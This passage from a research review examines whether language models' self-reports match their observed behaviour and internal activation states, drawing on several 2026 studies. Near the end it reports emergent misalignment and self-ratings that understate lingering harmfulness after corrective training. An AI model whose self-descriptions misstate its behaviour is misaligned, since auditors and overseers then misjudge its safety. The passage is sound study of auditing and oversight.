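| Deference | .97 | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | .94 | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .93 | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .94 | .40 | .20 | .53 |

On average, self-reports correlated with people's ratings at .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the ratings limits the possible correlation to the square root of their reliability. For guardedness, the reliability was .62, which allows a correlation of up to .79, so noise alone does not explain the observed −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average system, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

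The reliability for verbosity was only .31, which limited the correlation to about .56, so the observed .40 was most of what was possible. Language models may describe their verbosity more accurately than their caution because verbosity carries less moral weight. But verbosity is also the factor that depends most on one developer, and the 95% interval for its correlation runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a system wrote (.12).

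With 25 respondents, the interval for any single factor is wide, and the 20 requests cover only a narrow range of behaviour. The conclusion is based on the average across the five factors and on the contrast with people and AI judges, who agreed with each other at .51 about the same systems.

For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much more with the AI judges (.53) than with people (.18), and length and formatting did not explain this. The difference in agreement only just reached significance (p = .042, without correction for multiple tests). If it holds up, a developer whose automated audit checked self-reports against AI judges alone would conclude that they were valid, despite their much lower agreement with people.

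The self-reports did not even agree across formats. Statements and scenarios written to measure the same tendency ranked the 25 systems in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. The answers within each format may be consistent and still not describe the language model.

#### Stable behaviour exists

Recent studies of behaviour suggest that language models have dispositions to report, so a lack of them is unlikely to explain inaccurate self-reports. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed 18 language models on 86 everyday tasks and classified how they worked on 23 dimensions, such as when they asked the user questions and how they handled conflicting requirements. In 90% of cases, a system's profile on half of the tasks was closer to its own profile on the other half than to any other system's.

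Fourteen of these systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then answered multiple-choice questions about how they typically behaved. Their usual answer matched their most common behaviour on 50.9% of the dimensions, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Individual systems ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, however, since someone who knew only what AI agents usually do would probably beat it too.

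Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, found a similar split in older open-weight systems from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, and gave each scenario two sensible ways to act so that neither was obviously the good one. Profiles from two halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.93, but the profiles differed from questionnaire scores by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where the models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were, an error that self-flattery cannot explain.

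Part of the 22.7-point difference may come from comparing two different scales, since a questionnaire score of 60% need not correspond to acting that way in 60% of scenarios. Liu and colleagues also found that behaviour depended on the role. Profiles from first-person choices and from tasks correlated at only 0.63, so even an accurate report about one would only roughly describe the other.

### Ratings compared with internal states

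Some self-reports are about feelings, and there may be no behaviour to check them against. In welfare assessments, developers already ask language models to rate their own mood. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with internal activations in eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers first built probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they told the language model to answer neutral questions happily and then sadly, and took the difference between its average activations as the probe's direction. The probe score measures how far the activations point in that direction at any moment. They built the other three probes the same way. When they shifted the activations along these directions, an AI judge usually recognised the intended state in the replies,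 so the probes captured something real, though perhaps only the mood of the text.

Each language model then held 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every turn the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9, for instance of how happy the language model was "right now", and then removed the question so that it could not affect later turns. They analysed the ratings with a multilevel model:

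$$r_{mkt}=\beta_{0m}+\beta_{1m}\ln t+\beta_{2m}z_{mkt}+u_{mk}+v_{mk}\ln t+w_k+\varepsilon_{mkt}$$

The rating by language model *m* on topic *k* at turn *t* is r_mkt, and z_mkt is the probe score. The term β_1m accounts for drift in ratings over a conversation. Without it, ratings and probe scores that merely both rose over ten turns would seem connected. The terms *u*, *v* and *w* allow for differences between conversations and between topics. The coefficient β_2m is the association between rating and probe score after these adjustments.

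The association between ratings and probe scores depended on when the researchers read the probe. When they read it during the reply before the question, the association was 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score, depending on the state. When they read it as the language model began to answer the question, the association was 0.09 to 0.33. There was almost no association when they read it at the start of an ordinary next reply, so the later position in the conversation did not explain the increase.

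Asking for a happiness rating moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. The rating therefore mostly reflects a condition that arises after the question is asked, while a welfare assessor wants to know about the condition before it.

The ratings also did not distinguish the states well. Each rating should follow the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three, but this happened in only 9 of 32 combinations of language model and state, and random matching would give eight. The four ratings tended to rise and fall together, although the probe scores did not. This would happen if the language models had a general habit of giving high or low numbers. Response bias had a similar effect on the questionnaire scores of the 56 language models described earlier. A language model's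 rating of its own state was also related almost as strongly to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant".

Pushing the activations along a probe's direction did, however, change the matching rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the language models' ratings depend on these internal directions. Martorell and Bianchi tested one wording of each question and used models far smaller than current frontier models, but among those they tested, larger models gave ratings no more closely tied to the state before the question.

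### Where stated preferences did predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report the strongest agreement between stated preferences and behaviour, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five unnamed frontier language models to choose between 72 donation recipients, two at a time. In separate queries, they asked which of two recipients a user should give money to. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice involving recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences, and because the queries were separate, an earlier answer could not have primed a later one.

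The agreement between self-reports and behaviour weakened when the behaviour was less like the question. The researchers told the language models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One leaned the other way, and two showed no clear effect. None showed an effect on harder tasks that required tools, though these tests were too small to detect a slight one.

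In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the same limit on open-ended writing. They gave seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A Thurstonian model, the kind used for forced-choice questionnaires, assigned each outcome a utility and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it. The preferences were extremely coherent by the usual psychometric standards.

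The language models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition where winning would bring about an outcome they ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. The same judges preferred work written after an explicit plea for effort 76.8% of the time, so the language models could do better and the judges could tell. The work was worse than usual when winning would fund something plainly harmful. A stated consequence could therefore affect the quality of the writing, but the language models' fitted preferences did not.

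Much of this difference seems to come from how similar the question is to the behaviour. Choosing a recipient and recommending one are both short verbal choices between the same two names, and a learned association between a name and approval would be enough to determine both. Writing a better essay for a favoured cause requires the preference to affect a very different activity. The theory of planned behaviour also predicted better than the Big Five because its measures were about the specific act being predicted. A generic-agent control would still be useful for the donation result, because all five systems might share a widely held opinion of the recipients.

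Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers ask, and criticise the heavy reliance on forced choices between two options. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model to language models' stated preferences and used it to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, where no planning is needed. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the language models would take for themselves. Errors about the other player's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the language model.

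#### Self-ratings after harmful training

The most encouraging result for safety comes from *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Narrow training of this kind can make a language model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies to provocative prompts were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

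| Stage | Harmfulness, trivia | Self-rating, trivia | Harmfulness, code | Self-rating, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. General knowledge about AI assistants cannot easily explain this correlation, because all versions of the same size started from the same language model and differed only in their later training. The versions also differed from each other far more than the ordinary runs in Han and colleagues' study did, so a real connection had more chance to appear.

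The self-rating might still be an effect of the training instead of a report on the model's behaviour. A language model trained to give wrong answers could give a wrong answer when asked whether it is harmless. However, the versions trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful, though they were not trained to give false answers to trivia, which weakens this explanation. Alternatively, the models may have learned to play a villain, and describing themselves as harmful may be part of the role. This might not matter to an auditor, as long as the self-description and the behaviour changed together.

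Self-ratings did not always match behaviour. After corrective training on trivia, the average self-rating fell most of the way back to its original level, but the replies were still about six times as harmful as at the start. The gap was largest in the two smaller model sizes. A developer relying on the self-ratings would have concluded that the corrective training had nearly worked.
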